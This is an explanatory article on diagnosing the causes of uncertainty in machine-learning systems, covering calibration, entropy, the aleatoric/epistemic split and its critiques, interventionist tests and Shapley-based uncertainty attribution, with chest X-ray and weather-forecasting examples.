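# Explaining why an AI system is uncertain, and not only how uncertain it is

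## What does a confidence score leave out, and what would a diagnosis add?

Uncertainty estimation is the branch of machine learning that studies how far people can rely on a system's outputs. It usually produces a confidence score, which is the system's own estimate, as a single number, of the probability that an output is correct. A smaller body of work also covers the cause of the uncertainty. The same middling score can result from a noisy image, a question with two readings, a subject missing from the training data, or contradictions among the documents a system retrieved. A diagnosis is a statement that identifies one such cause specifically enough for someone to test it by changing that cause.

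Suppose a classifier checks chest X-rays for pneumonia, and on four images it returns "pneumonia" with a score of 0.6. The first image is blurred because the patient moved. The second is sharp but shows only a faint shadow, which is a borderline finding. The third came from a make of scanner that produced none of the training images. The fourth shows an obvious shadow, but experienced radiologists disagree about whether it is pneumonia.

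The blurred image should be retaken. The faint shadow would look the same in another image taken today, but might look different in two days. For the image from the unfamiliar scanner, the 0.6 score may be unreliable, so a radiologist should read the image without relying on the score, and the developers should collect more images from that scanner. A new image would not resolve the disagreement over the contested shadow. The physician needs to know that experts disagree on such cases, and probably needs a different kind of test.

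Doubtful findings like these are routine in radiology, but the doubt tends to be lost when the findings are used to train a classifier. Hauke, Wienholt and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian uncertainty estimation improves clinical decision making in medical AI agents*, trained a classifier on 137,593 radiographs. Annotators had graded most findings on a five-step scale, using the lowest step above "none" when they were uncertain. For training, the researchers converted every grade above "none" to "positive", so the labels no longer distinguished a doubtful shadow from a massive one. CheXpert, a public collection of 224,316 chest radiographs, does keep an "uncertain" label beside "positive" and "negative". Software assigned those labels from radiologists' notes, according to *Chest X-ray Classification using Deep Convolution Models on Low-resolution images* (2025), and one common way to handle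 the uncertain records is to leave them out. Even when the "uncertain" label is kept, it doesn't include the reason for the doubt.

### What the number means, and what it is enough for

*Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023), a textbook from the University of Tübingen, defines the confidence score for an input x as the probability that the system's output f(x) is correct. Scores are calibrated when they match how often outputs are correct in the long run, so that 60% of outputs scored 0.6 are correct.

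That is a claim about an average, which can hide large differences between kinds of case. Suppose the four kinds of X-ray are equally common among the cases with a score of 0.6, and later laboratory tests show that the classifier is right on 75% of the blurred images, 65% of the faint shadows, 60% of the contested ones and 40% of the images from the new scanner. The overall rate is 60%, so the score is perfectly calibrated over this mixture, even though the classifier does worse than a coin flip on images from the new scanner.

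Still, a calibrated score is enough for many decisions. Mucsányi and colleagues reproduce a table of penalties for a medical screening system: 10 for calling a diseased patient healthy, 1 for calling a healthy patient diseased, and 0.5 for answering "I don't know" and passing the case to a doctor. If the true probability of disease is 0.6, the expected penalty is 0.6 × 10 = 6 for "healthy", 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for "diseased", and 0.5 for "I don't know", so the system should answer "diseased". Given these three options and a score that is right for the case at hand, the cause of the doubt doesn't affect which answer is best.

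A diagnosis starts to matter when the system has more options. Suppose it can also request a retake, at a loss of 0.1, and a sharp image would settle the blurred case completely. A retake then reduces the total loss for that case from 0.4 to 0.1. For the contested shadow, a retake changes nothing and raises the total loss from 0.4 to 0.5, so the system would do better to answer at once. A diagnosis is therefore worth having when the available remedies work for some causes and not others. If the only choice is between accepting an answer and passing the case on, a good confidence score may be enough.

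Predictive entropy often stands in for the score. It measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible answers:

$$u(x) = -\sum_i P(y_i \mid x)\,\log P(y_i \mid x)$$

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) applies the entropy formula to a language model that has to choose between "supports", "refutes" and "neutral". Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are to base 2. A classifier that gives 0.6 to pneumonia and 0.4 to its absence has an entropy of −(0.6 × log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 × log₂ 0.4) = 0.97 bits. The maximum for two classes is 1 bit, when each has probability 0.5. Entropy falls to 0.08 bits at 0.99 and 0.01, and to zero when one class has probability 1.

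With two classes, the entropy follows from the score by this fixed formula, so all four X-rays get 0.97 bits and the entropy adds no information. With more classes, it can distinguish cases that have the same top score. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 give 0.97 bits, while 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 give 1.37. But entropy only describes how the probability is spread across the classes and doesn't explain why it is spread that way.

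An ensemble, which is a set of models trained for the same task, gives a little more information than a single confidence score because disagreement among the models serves as a measure of uncertainty. Mucsányi and colleagues reason that models which all fit the training data will agree on inputs like those in the data and will generally disagree on inputs unlike them. Five models that each return 0.6 have the same average as three that return 1 and two that return 0, so the average doesn't show the disagreement. Researchers usually read disagreement as a sign of epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what a model has not learned, rather than aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity in the data.

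A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Mucsányi and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that was trained mostly on daylight video and then has to drive at night. A hospital that replaces all its scanners also causes a distribution shift. An out-of-distribution input is a single input unlike those in the training data. An X-ray from a visiting patient's old hospital may be one if it was taken on an unfamiliar scanner.

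To test whether a system detects such inputs, researchers make or borrow strange ones. In *UQMIA* (2026), a tutorial on uncertainty in medical imaging, students corrupt and transform radiographs, then measure how well each method's uncertainty score separates them from ordinary held-out cases. *Confidence-Uncertainty Boundary Calibration for Bayesian Deep Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) tests whether a pneumonia screening system rejects images from an outside collection, NIH ChestX-ray14. A system could pass either test without indicating what is strange about an image, because both check only whether strange images are detected.

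### Being unsure and being wrong

So far the thing to be explained has been a low score. Errors need explaining too, and the two come apart in both directions.

Mucsányi and colleagues describe a classifier of bacterial gene sequences that is highly accurate on the kinds of bacteria in its database, but can assign an uncatalogued kind to one of the known classes with high confidence. Many proposed systems call for a diagnosis only when confidence drops below some threshold, so they would miss this mistake.

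Hauke and colleagues ranked their classifier's outputs by confidence score alone. The ranking separated mistakes from correct calls with an AUROC of 0.74, averaged over eight findings, which means that a randomly chosen mistake had lower confidence than a randomly chosen correct call roughly 74% of the time. They then added a second measure, the variation in the output over 30 runs with random parts of the network switched off (a method similar to an ensemble that needs less compute). This raised the AUROC to 0.77, which still leaves nearly a quarter of such pairs in which the mistake is ranked as more reliable than the correct call.

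Language models can appear more certain when a question becomes ambiguous. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) took questions with one correct answer and removed key context, so that nobody could answer them without asking what was meant. This lowered the models' uncertainty estimates in every family of methods tested, although one would expect it to raise them. A system that asks the user for clarification whenever its confidence is low would therefore miss many of the questions that most need clarifying.

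A system can also be uncertain without being wrong. Goloburda and colleagues use the example of a request to name an animal that lives in the desert. A model may spread its probability over camels, scorpions and lizards, which produces high entropy even though any of these answers would be correct.

The reason the score is 0.6 and not 0.95 can therefore differ from the reason the system answered pneumonia when the lungs were clear, even for the same image. Blur might account for the score. The wrong answer might come from a marker that one hospital prints on its films, if most of that hospital's patients in the training data had pneumonia. A sharper image would then make things worse, because the classifier would detect the marker more easily.

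### Four levels of report

Reports of uncertainty differ in how much they commit to. The least committal is a number, such as the 0.6 or its entropy.

A system can also report which part of the input it is uncertain about. In an example from Mucsányi and colleagues, a system identifies a person from a blurry photograph and returns a separate confidence for each feature, 0.99 for hair colour, 0.39 for eye colour and 0.1 for ear shape. For an X-ray, the equivalent might be a map highlighting the lower left lung. The map would show a radiologist where to look, but it would fit all four explanations of the 0.6, since blur, a faint shadow, a scanner artefact and a contested shadow can all occur in the lower left lung.

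A named cause is more informative than a location. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives the example of a system that identifies bird species. Given a blurry photograph, the system reports that it found a bird but that "the image quality is too low to identify it." Unlike a location, this explanation can be wrong about the cause. If a sharp photograph of the same bird leaves the system just as unsure, image quality was not the reason.

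The fullest report is a written explanation, which can connect several causes and recommend what to do about them. For example, it might explain that the patient moved and the blur hides the edge of the shadow, and that this edge distinguishes pneumonia from fluid, so the image should be taken again. *UQMIA* points out that clinicians already work this way, reporting a likelihood, a confidence, a list of candidate conditions and a recommended action rather than a label alone. But a fluent explanation can be plausible without being faithful to what actually drove the model.

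One of the four principles in the NIST report, "knowledge limits", holds that a system should operate only under the conditions for which it was designed and only when it reaches sufficient confidence in its output. Phillips and colleagues describe two ways a system can exceed these limits: the input may lie outside its domain, like a picture of an apple given to the bird classifier, or its confidence in the best answer may fall below an internal threshold. A bare score is enough for the second case, because the system can decline to answer when the score is under 0.7. It is enough for the first only if the score drops for apples, and the bacteria example gives some reason to doubt that it does. The principle's wording does not require the system to state a cause in either case, so the blurry-bird output goes beyond it.

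*Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks at agents, which are systems that carry out a task in several steps with tools and searches, with one component handing its result to the next. When a component chooses between two search queries, the next component receives the same query whether the choice was confident or nearly a tie. Attaching a confidence score helps with this, but the paper argues that a number is the wrong kind of information to pass on, because it can flag a risk but often can't identify why the step is risky or which recovery fits (verifying, retrying, asking the user, or giving up).

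A richer report seems to help with recovery, but it does not necessarily make a better warning. *HalluPrism* (2026) describes a method that derives a signature of each failure from how a model responds to perturbations, for models that work with images as well as text. The signature was then compressed into one number and used to rank answers by correctness. The best version reached an AUROC of 0.767, against 0.783 for the plain confidence score. Among the 5% of answers that each measure ranked as safest, the error rate was 1.8% for the plain score, 2.3% for the best compressed signature and 29% for the worst. The signature was better suited to sorting failures into types and matching them to the right remedy.

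Hauke and colleagues found something similar when they gave the outputs of their X-ray classifier to an AI agent that had to accept each finding or escalate it. With the raw scores and uncertainty values, the agent committed to a wrong call on 8.5% of the findings where the classifier was unreliable. This fell to 2.7% when those values were reduced to a yes-or-no warning flag.

### How to test a diagnosis

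"The image is blurred" can be true of an image without being a correct diagnosis of why the system is uncertain. The interventionist account of causation, which the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl have both developed, gives the most useful explanation of the difference.

Woodward (2000), in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences*, uses the example of a barometer. Falling air pressure causes both storms and a drop in the barometer reading, so the reading predicts storms very well. But fixing the dial at a randomly chosen reading would have no effect on the storms. Woodward holds that an explanation must cite factors that one could, at least in principle, use to control the outcome, so the barometer reading does not explain the storms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes Pearl's notation for the same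 distinction. P(storm | reading = low) is the probability of a storm given that someone observes a low reading. P(storm | do(reading = low)) is the probability given that someone has set the reading low, and it equals the ordinary probability of a storm.

Blur can go along with low confidence scores without causing them. Suppose that one ward of the hospital has an old machine that blurs its images, and that its patients also tend to come in early, when the shadows are still faint. Blur will then go along with low scores across the hospital's records, even if it has never lowered one. A method that learned from those records to print "poor image quality" next to a score of 0.6 would look quite good. But if the faint shadows were lowering the scores, a new machine would make the images sharper and the scores would stay low.

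A diagnosis should at least state what would have had to be different for the system to be sure, or to be right. Such a diagnosis answers what Woodward calls "what-if-things-had-been-different questions", just as an explanation of a gas's pressure gives the pressure it would have had at another temperature. "The case is difficult" does not meet this standard, but "the image is blurred" does if it comes with the claim that a sharp image of the same chest would have scored, say, 0.95.

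In a review of research from philosophy and psychology on contrastive explanation, Miller (2017), *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, reports that people ask why something happened rather than something else they expected, which he calls the foil. In his example, Elizabeth opened the door because she was hot. That explains why she didn't leave the door closed, but not why she didn't turn on the air conditioning instead, since being hot is a reason to do either. Miller (2018), *Contrastive Explanation*, adds that citing a bird's beak and feathers doesn't explain why it is not a magpie, because magpies have those too.

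The natural foil for a score of 0.6 is a high score on a comparable image. A chest X-ray flattens overlapping organs into one picture, which surely contributes to the doubt about every chest X-ray. But it contributes equally for images that score 0.99, so it can't explain why this one scored lower. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts the general theory that all causal explanations are contrastive and thinks older theories can account for them if they are. His doubt doesn't affect the test, which requires only that someone who asks about a low score is comparing it with a higher one, as is nearly always the case.

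The most demanding test is to remove the named cause and watch. If U stands for the uncertainty (or the rate of error) and c for a candidate cause, the effect of c on an input x is

$$\Delta_c = U(x) - U(x \text{ with } c \text{ removed})$$

and the diagnosis is right to name c only if this difference is larger for c than for the other candidates. Say a sharp retake moves the score from 0.6 to 0.95. The entropy falls from 0.97 bits to 0.29, a drop of 0.68. If adjusting the image to look like the output of a familiar scanner lowers it by only 0.05, blur is the better diagnosis. The comparison matters, because almost any clean-up of an image might lower the entropy a little. It is also worth measuring error along with uncertainty. A change that takes a wrong answer from 0.6 to 0.95 has removed the doubt and kept the mistake.

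This test can go wrong in several ways. Woodward requires that an intervention affect the outcome only through the factor it is supposed to change. His example of a violation is a drug trial in which patients learn that they are getting the drug and recover because of that. Blurring an image with software can violate the same requirement. It removes detail, but it may also produce a texture that no real X-ray has, and the classifier may be responding to that texture.

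The test can also miss a real cause when another cause is enough to produce the same effect. If an image is both blurred and from an unknown scanner, and either alone would lower the score to 0.6, then removing only the blur leaves the score unchanged. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a causal effect relative to background circumstances. In practice, this means removing candidate causes in combination as well as one at a time.

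Adding a cause of uncertainty is often easier than removing one. *Uncertainty quantification via localized gradients for deep learning-based medical image assessments* added two kinds of noise and one kind of smoothing, in 11 steps each, to 27 CT scans from a liver dataset, and tested whether its uncertainty measure rose as the images got worse. This is a proper intervention and a sensible first check. But if the measure rises under all three treatments, the rise alone does not distinguish noise from smoothing. Results from artificial damage may also not carry over to natural damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses this problem for earthquakes, which nobody can set off at will. A small model of two continental plates is evidence about real ones only if the same causal processes are at work in both. Experiments would likewise need to establish whether software blur resembles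 the blur from a patient moving.

Different causes should also yield different diagnoses, but a method can fail to do this and still look accurate if one cause dominates the test set. *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025) separates three reasons why a language model may be unsure of a query: missing documents, ambiguity in the query, and a lack of capacity in the model. The weaker models in the study tended to call the query ambiguous whatever the reason was. Such a model would score very well on a set of ambiguous queries. Researchers can detect this failure by writing several versions of one question, each with a single known cause of uncertainty, and checking whether the diagnosis changes with the cause.

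Finally, a diagnosis should point to a remedy. Goloburda and colleagues chose the three sources of uncertainty in their study partly for this reason. If the model lacks knowledge, it should abstain or look the answer up. If the question is ambiguous, it should ask the user. If the question has many valid answers, no remedy is needed, because any of them will do. Two labels that always lead to the same action may not be worth separating. This requirement is stricter than Woodward's, which is only that control be possible in principle, and many true explanations offer no practical remedy. The contested X-ray is nearly such a case. No retake or additional training data will make the radiologists agree, so the best remedy available is to tell the physician this before the physician acts on the 0.6.

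## Can doubt from noise be told apart from doubt from ignorance?

The oldest way to explain a model's uncertainty is to split it into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise or ambiguity, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from what the model has not learned. The distinction is older than machine learning, but it caught on there after Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal applied it to computer vision in 2017. They described epistemic uncertainty as "uncertainty which can be explained away given enough data". In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) calls this the field's most cited definition. A 2021 survey by Eyke Hüllermeier and Willem Waegeman uses the same criterion and treats aleatoric uncertainty as the part that cannot be reduced.

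Telling the two kinds of doubt apart would help people choose the right remedy. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2024) compares two photographs. One shows an unfamiliar object in plain view. The uncertainty should be epistemic, and a person or a better model may recognise the object. In the other, something blocks the object. That uncertainty should be aleatoric, and a person looking at the same photograph would do no better, so the remedy is to take a new picture.

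### Splitting the entropy

The usual way to get two numbers is to split the entropy of an ensemble. Suppose there are M models, model m gives answer y the probability p_m(y), and p̄(y) is the average over the models. The total uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction:

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_y \bar p(y)\log \bar p(y) = -\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_y p_m(y)\log \bar p(y)$$

The second step only writes out the average in front of the logarithm. Replacing log p̄(y) with log p_m(y) − log[p_m(y)/p̄(y)] then gives

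$$H(\bar p) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_y p_m(y)\log\frac{p_m(y)}{\bar p(y)}}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

The aleatoric term is the average of the members' own entropies. The epistemic term measures how far the members are from their average, and it is zero when they all agree. It is also the mutual information between the answer and the choice of member, which is the number of bits one would expect to learn about an answer drawn from a random member's probabilities by finding out which member it was. *probly* (2026), a software library, computes the split from ten copies of a network that start from different random weights.

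Here is the split for some small ensembles of pneumonia classifiers, in bits:

| Probability of pneumonia from each member | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.97 |

In the second row, each member is almost sure, with an entropy of 0.08 bits, but their average prediction is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The remaining 0.92 bits are disagreement between the members. The last two rows are the five-model ensembles from the previous section, which the split distinguishes even though they have the same average score.

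But the formula only measures whether the members agree. Two models that have learned nothing useful about an image may both return 0.5, and the formula then counts their ignorance as noise.

### Distributional uncertainty

In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (2018), Andrey Malinin and Mark Gales added a third category, distributional uncertainty. It arises when an input comes from a different distribution than the training data, like the X-ray from the unfamiliar scanner. An ensemble captures this uncertainty only if its members disagree about the input, which depends on how they were built and trained. Malinin and Gales wanted a model to represent unfamiliarity directly.

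Their network outputs a distribution over possible probabilities rather than a single set of probabilities. For a case of known noise, the distribution should be a narrow peak around 0.5, much as one might describe a coin after a thousand flips. For an unfamiliar input, it should be flat from 0 to 1. Both average to 0.5, so an ordinary score would be the same. If μ stands for the class probabilities, θ for the network's parameters and D for the training data, the full prediction is

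$$P(y \mid x, D) = \iint \underbrace{P(y \mid \mu)}_{\text{data}}\;\underbrace{p(\mu \mid x, \theta)}_{\text{distributional}}\;\underbrace{p(\theta \mid D)}_{\text{model}}\;d\mu\,d\theta$$

The "data" factor corresponds to aleatoric uncertainty. The "model" factor is epistemic uncertainty in a narrower sense, namely doubt about which parameters are right.

The network has to learn when to output a flat distribution, and Malinin and Gales trained it to do so with examples of out-of-distribution inputs. How well this training carries over to other kinds of unfamiliar input is a separate problem, which belongs with methods for detecting such inputs. The entropy formula is also flawed, because it can label most of the uncertainty as noise even when every probability from 0 to 1 is equally plausible. With two classes, it gives a total of 1 bit in that case, of which 0.72 bits are aleatoric.

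### Do the two numbers measure different things?

*Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introductory text, illustrates how the epistemic estimate should fall as a training set grows, while the aleatoric estimate stays roughly level. Researchers have disagreed about whether real methods behave this way since the first benchmark on the question, published by three researchers who co-wrote the Tübingen textbook.

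In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) applied the entropy formula to twelve methods, including ensembles and networks that output a distribution over probabilities. For each method, they ranked photographs from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, once by estimated doubt from noise and once by estimated doubt from ignorance. The rank correlations between the two ran from 0.78 to 0.99, where 1 means the same order. The rankings should have differed a good deal if the estimates measured different things. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve methods.

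Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet has relatively few ambiguous photographs, so models also have less data to learn from for such images. Mucsányi and colleagues estimated the unavoidable part by comparing the models' epistemic estimates with the disagreement among human annotators, and found a correlation of at most 0.45.

They did find one pair of estimates with a rank correlation of only 0.15, from the Mahalanobis method and a plain classifier. The Mahalanobis method measures how far an image's internal features are from those of the training images. It was the best method at separating corrupted photographs from clean ones, and it had no correlation with annotators' disagreement. That looks promising, but the researchers had trained the method on corruptions of the same severity, and its lead disappeared at the next severity up.

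De Jong and colleagues reply that correlation is the wrong test, because even two perfect estimates would be correlated if ambiguous images also tended to be rare. Each estimate has to rise with its own kind of uncertainty and stay the same when only the other kind changes. The first condition is not enough alone, because total uncertainty would meet it for both kinds.

So they varied one kind of uncertainty at a time, which applies the interventionist test to a whole training set. To vary epistemic uncertainty, they trained models on between 1% and 100% of the data. To vary aleatoric uncertainty, they shuffled the labels of between 0% and 100% of the examples. In both cases, they measured the added uncertainty by the loss of accuracy.

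For an ensemble trained from scratch on ImageNet, the epistemic estimate behaved as it should. Its correlation with the loss of accuracy was 0.97 when the amount of data varied and 0.02 when label noise varied. The aleatoric estimate followed label noise almost perfectly, but its correlation was also 0.95 in absolute value when the amount of data varied, where it should have been close to zero. On CIFAR-10, the aleatoric estimate usually rose as the training set grew. At least for this kind of ensemble, a change in the epistemic estimate is therefore fairly good evidence about missing data, but a change in the aleatoric estimate could come from either label noise or the amount of data.

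The result also depends on how the models were trained. When de Jong and colleagues took networks already trained on ImageNet and adapted them to CIFAR-10, each estimate had a correlation above 0.9 with the kind of uncertainty it was supposed to ignore. They suggest that pretraining may explain the earlier benchmark's ImageNet result, which also came from pretrained networks. Pretraining is probably not the full explanation, because they report that the benchmark's CIFAR-10 model was not pretrained, and its correlations were at least as high.

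These experiments also concern averages over a dataset. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge that a method could pass them and still be wrong about individual images, and people usually want a diagnosis for an individual image.

With real data, nobody knows the true amount of uncertainty that comes from noise (aleatoric) or from ignorance (epistemic). *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by keeping the inputs of 13 real datasets and generating new outcomes from random functions with a known amount of noise, so that the uncertainty remaining after a given training sample can be calculated. The paper compares the estimates of 17 methods with the true values across 312 tasks, all of which involve predicting a number rather than a class. Rank correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric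 uncertainty and from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty.

Whether the estimates were too entangled depended on how epistemic uncertainty was defined. When it was defined as the spread of functions that still fit the data, the true values of the two kinds of uncertainty had a correlation of 0.42. The estimates from an ensemble of neural networks had a correlation of 0.36, so they were no more entangled than the true values. When the definition also included the model's systematic error, most methods' estimates were more entangled than they should have been. All 17 methods tracked the spread better than the version that includes systematic error. This limits their use for explaining mistakes, because the members of an ensemble can agree on the same wrong answer.

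The correlation between estimates of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty varies widely across applications. *Calibrated Decomposition of Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Deep Features* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.048 in a system that tracks objects in video. In *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning for Wildfire Danger Forecasting* (2025), one model had a rank correlation of 0.91, even though the two estimates came from distinct methods. Low correlation doesn't prove much, because Wizgall and colleagues found that the least entangled methods were not necessarily the most accurate. Checking each estimate against something outside the model is more informative. *Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) does this for a model built to keep the two apart. Its epistemic estimate followed prediction errors, and its aleatoric estimate followed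 disagreement among people on the datasets that recorded such disagreement.

### When the same doubt changes category

Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) argue in *Position* that the categories of doubt from noise and doubt from ignorance are unclear, and that they fit language model agents especially badly. If they are right that the categories are unclear, a better estimator would not help.

One of their examples is a model that has narrowed the probability of "yes" to two options, 0 or 1. The entropy formula gives this model the maximum epistemic uncertainty, because the two options disagree completely. Other researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how many explanations remain possible, and they would put it close to zero, because only two are left out of infinitely many. A third group measures it by distance from the training data and would need to know how much data there was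 nearby.

The category can also change with the type of model. If someone fits a straight line to data that follow a curve, more data will not remove the error, so it would have to be called aleatoric if only straight lines are considered. It would be called epistemic if curves are considered too, because fitting one could remove it.

Whether uncertainty counts as aleatoric or epistemic can also change with the information available. Suppose a user asks a chatbot when the first Harry Potter film came out, without naming a country. Given only those words, no amount of training would settle the answer, so the uncertainty is aleatoric. But the chatbot could ask which country the user means, which makes the uncertainty reducible and therefore epistemic, at least until the chatbot runs out of useful questions. Kirchhof and colleagues draw here on a 2009 paper by the engineers Armen Der Kiureghian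 and Ove Ditlevsen, who concluded that the labels reflect a modeller's choice about which uncertainties to try to reduce. The blocked photograph has the same problem, because its uncertainty is supposed to be irreducible but a new picture would reduce it.

Young formalizes this kind of worry in a proof, which can be described with two rooms. In room A, every label is a fresh flip of a fair coin. In room B, every label is the same, set in advance by a single hidden flip. A model is trained only on data from room A and must predict a label in room B. The best possible prediction is a probability of 0.5. The entropy formula counts the whole bit of uncertainty as epistemic, because someone who knew the hidden flip would have no doubt. But a million more examples from room A would leave the uncertainty at exactly one bit, and a single example from room B would remove it.

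This uncertainty is therefore epistemic by the standard measure, but not by the standard definition if that means "more training data removes it". Young proposes dividing epistemic uncertainty into the part that more of the same data would remove and the part that only a different source of data would remove. Uncertainty about the unfamiliar scanner is mostly of the second kind. A hospital could add another 100,000 images from its old machines and learn very little about the new one. Adding data that contains only a few relevant examples helps slowly. If one example in 10,000 comes from room B, a thousand extra examples will probably include none.

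Young also argues that ensemble disagreement is a poor measure of epistemic uncertainty. If training makes all the members converge on the same predictor, their disagreement shrinks to zero even though the real uncertainty remains. If training lets them differ away from the training data, the size of their disagreement depends on how widely the engineers spread the starting weights.

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (Bickford Smith et al., 2024) argues that the trouble comes from using two words for too many quantities. "Aleatoric" has referred to four that can all differ: the noise in the training data, the noise in the evaluation data, the members' average entropy, and the entropy that would remain after unlimited training data. The terms of the entropy formula are at best estimates of how much uncertainty unlimited data would remove and how much would remain, and they can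 be far off.

### What the split is still good for

Kirchhof and colleagues criticize the split but agree that the terms quickly convey the rough intention behind a method, and that the split matters in training, particularly for choosing which examples to label next. They ask only that researchers say what they mean by each term and what they want the estimate for. Bickford Smith and colleagues, also critics, offer a reason why the disagreement term works for choosing examples even though it can be a bad estimate of the uncertainty that endless data would remove. It approximates how much the next example would reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, a more modest but often useful quantity.

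A defender can also say that "reducible" always meant reducible by some data, not necessarily by more of the same. Young accepts that this repairs the definition but points out that it doesn't match practice, since people who use the label to decide where to collect data usually plan to collect more from the same source. The repaired definition is better, but anyone who uses it has to state which data they mean.

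The split is therefore of limited use as a diagnosis. Of the four X-rays in the previous section, it would at best single out the one from the unfamiliar scanner. Developers would then know that collecting images might help, but they might collect the wrong ones unless they also found out that the scanner was the reason. The blurred image, the faint shadow and the contested shadow would all count as aleatoric, although each needs a different remedy. The label "aleatoric" does not identify anything specific that a technician could remove to see whether the uncertainty falls.

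### Naming the component instead

*Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting* (Almeida, Otero and colleagues, August 2026) takes a more cautious approach. It starts with Aardvark Weather, a three-stage system. An encoder turns raw observations from satellites, ground stations, ships and balloons into a map of the current atmosphere, a processor moves that map forward one day at a time, and a decoder turns the result into forecasts for individual weather stations. The original system produces a single forecast with no estimate of uncertainty.

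The researchers left the decoder as it was and added a separate source of randomness to each of the other two stages: learned noise in the encoder, and dropout in the processor, which switches off random parts of the network. They drew the encoder noise seven times and ran the processor seven times from each draw, for 49 forecasts in all. If a is the encoder noise and ω the dropout, the variance of a forecast y splits exactly:

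$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_a\big(\mathbb{E}_\omega[y \mid a]\big)}_{\text{encoder}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_a\big(\mathrm{Var}_\omega[y \mid a]\big)}_{\text{dropout}}$$

The encoder part measures how much the averages of the seven groups differ, and the dropout part measures how much the forecasts differ within a group. Almeida and colleagues named the parts after these components and treated the natural interpretation, that the encoder part is aleatoric and the dropout part epistemic, as a hypothesis.

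To test whether the encoder variance reflects uncertainty about the observations, they withheld one type of observation at a time and kept all the random draws the same. If it does, the encoder variance should rise and the dropout variance should stay the same. Withholding the most influential instrument, a satellite sounder called IASI, raised the encoder variance by 66% to 84% over the first four days and changed the dropout variance by about 10% at most. Withholding the least influential source, weather balloons, changed both variances by about 1% or less.

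A diagnosis needs this sort of test, and the encoder part did well on it. The total variance changed by only −3% to +4% when IASI was missing, so a forecaster looking only at the total would hardly have noticed the loss of the most important instrument. The component's name is also more useful than "aleatoric" because it points to better or additional observations as the remedy, whereas "irreducible" would suggest that nothing could be done.

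The evidence for the dropout part is weaker, because the study has no matching experiment that changes the processor's training data to check whether the dropout variance responds. Almeida and colleagues note that when the dropout rate is fixed, as it was here, the spread cannot adapt to the amount of training data, even though this adaptation is supposed to define epistemic uncertainty.

The size of each share is uncertain too. In the main system, the encoder accounted for about 13% of the variance on the first day. In a version whose stages the researchers had trained separately, it accounted for 14%. They then trained that version's processor on starting maps without the added noise, so that it could not learn to compensate for errors in the maps. The encoder's share rose to 25%, which means some of the apparent uncertainty about the model had been uncertainty about the observations.

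## Which parts of an input make a model uncertain?

The weather researchers divided uncertainty among the stages of a forecasting system. Researchers can also divide it among the features of a single input, such as the pixels of an X-ray or the entries in a patient's record. The result is called an uncertainty attribution, and for images it is usually a heat map. A doctor could use one to re-examine the part of an image that led to a score of 0.6, and a developer could compare many of them to look for gaps in the training data.

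A feature can affect a model's uncertainty without affecting its prediction, so ordinary explanations of predictions don't show which features make a model uncertain. *Explaining Predictive Uncertainty with Information Theoretic Shapley Values* (Watson, O'Hara and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with two features, X and Z, both random numbers between 0 and 1. The outcome follows a normal distribution with mean X and standard deviation Z. The best prediction is X, so a method that explains the prediction attributes none of it to Z, even though Z determines how far off the prediction is likely to be.

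### Sharing out the entropy

Watson and colleagues divide the uncertainty among the parts of an input using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. Each contributor's share is the average amount it adds when it joins, taken over every order in which the contributors could join.

Suppose a classifier uses two features of a patient, a shadow on the X-ray and a fever. Among all patients, 11% have pneumonia (an entropy of 0.50 bits). The probability of pneumonia is 30% given only the shadow (0.88 bits), 20% given only the fever (0.72 bits) and 60% given both (0.97 bits). Together, the two features raise the entropy by 0.47 bits, which is the amount to divide between them.

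| Order | Shadow adds | Fever adds |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow, then fever | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| Fever, then shadow | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.315 | 0.155 |

With d features, the Shapley value of feature j is

$$\phi_j = \sum_{S \not\ni j} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{j\}) - v(S)\big]$$

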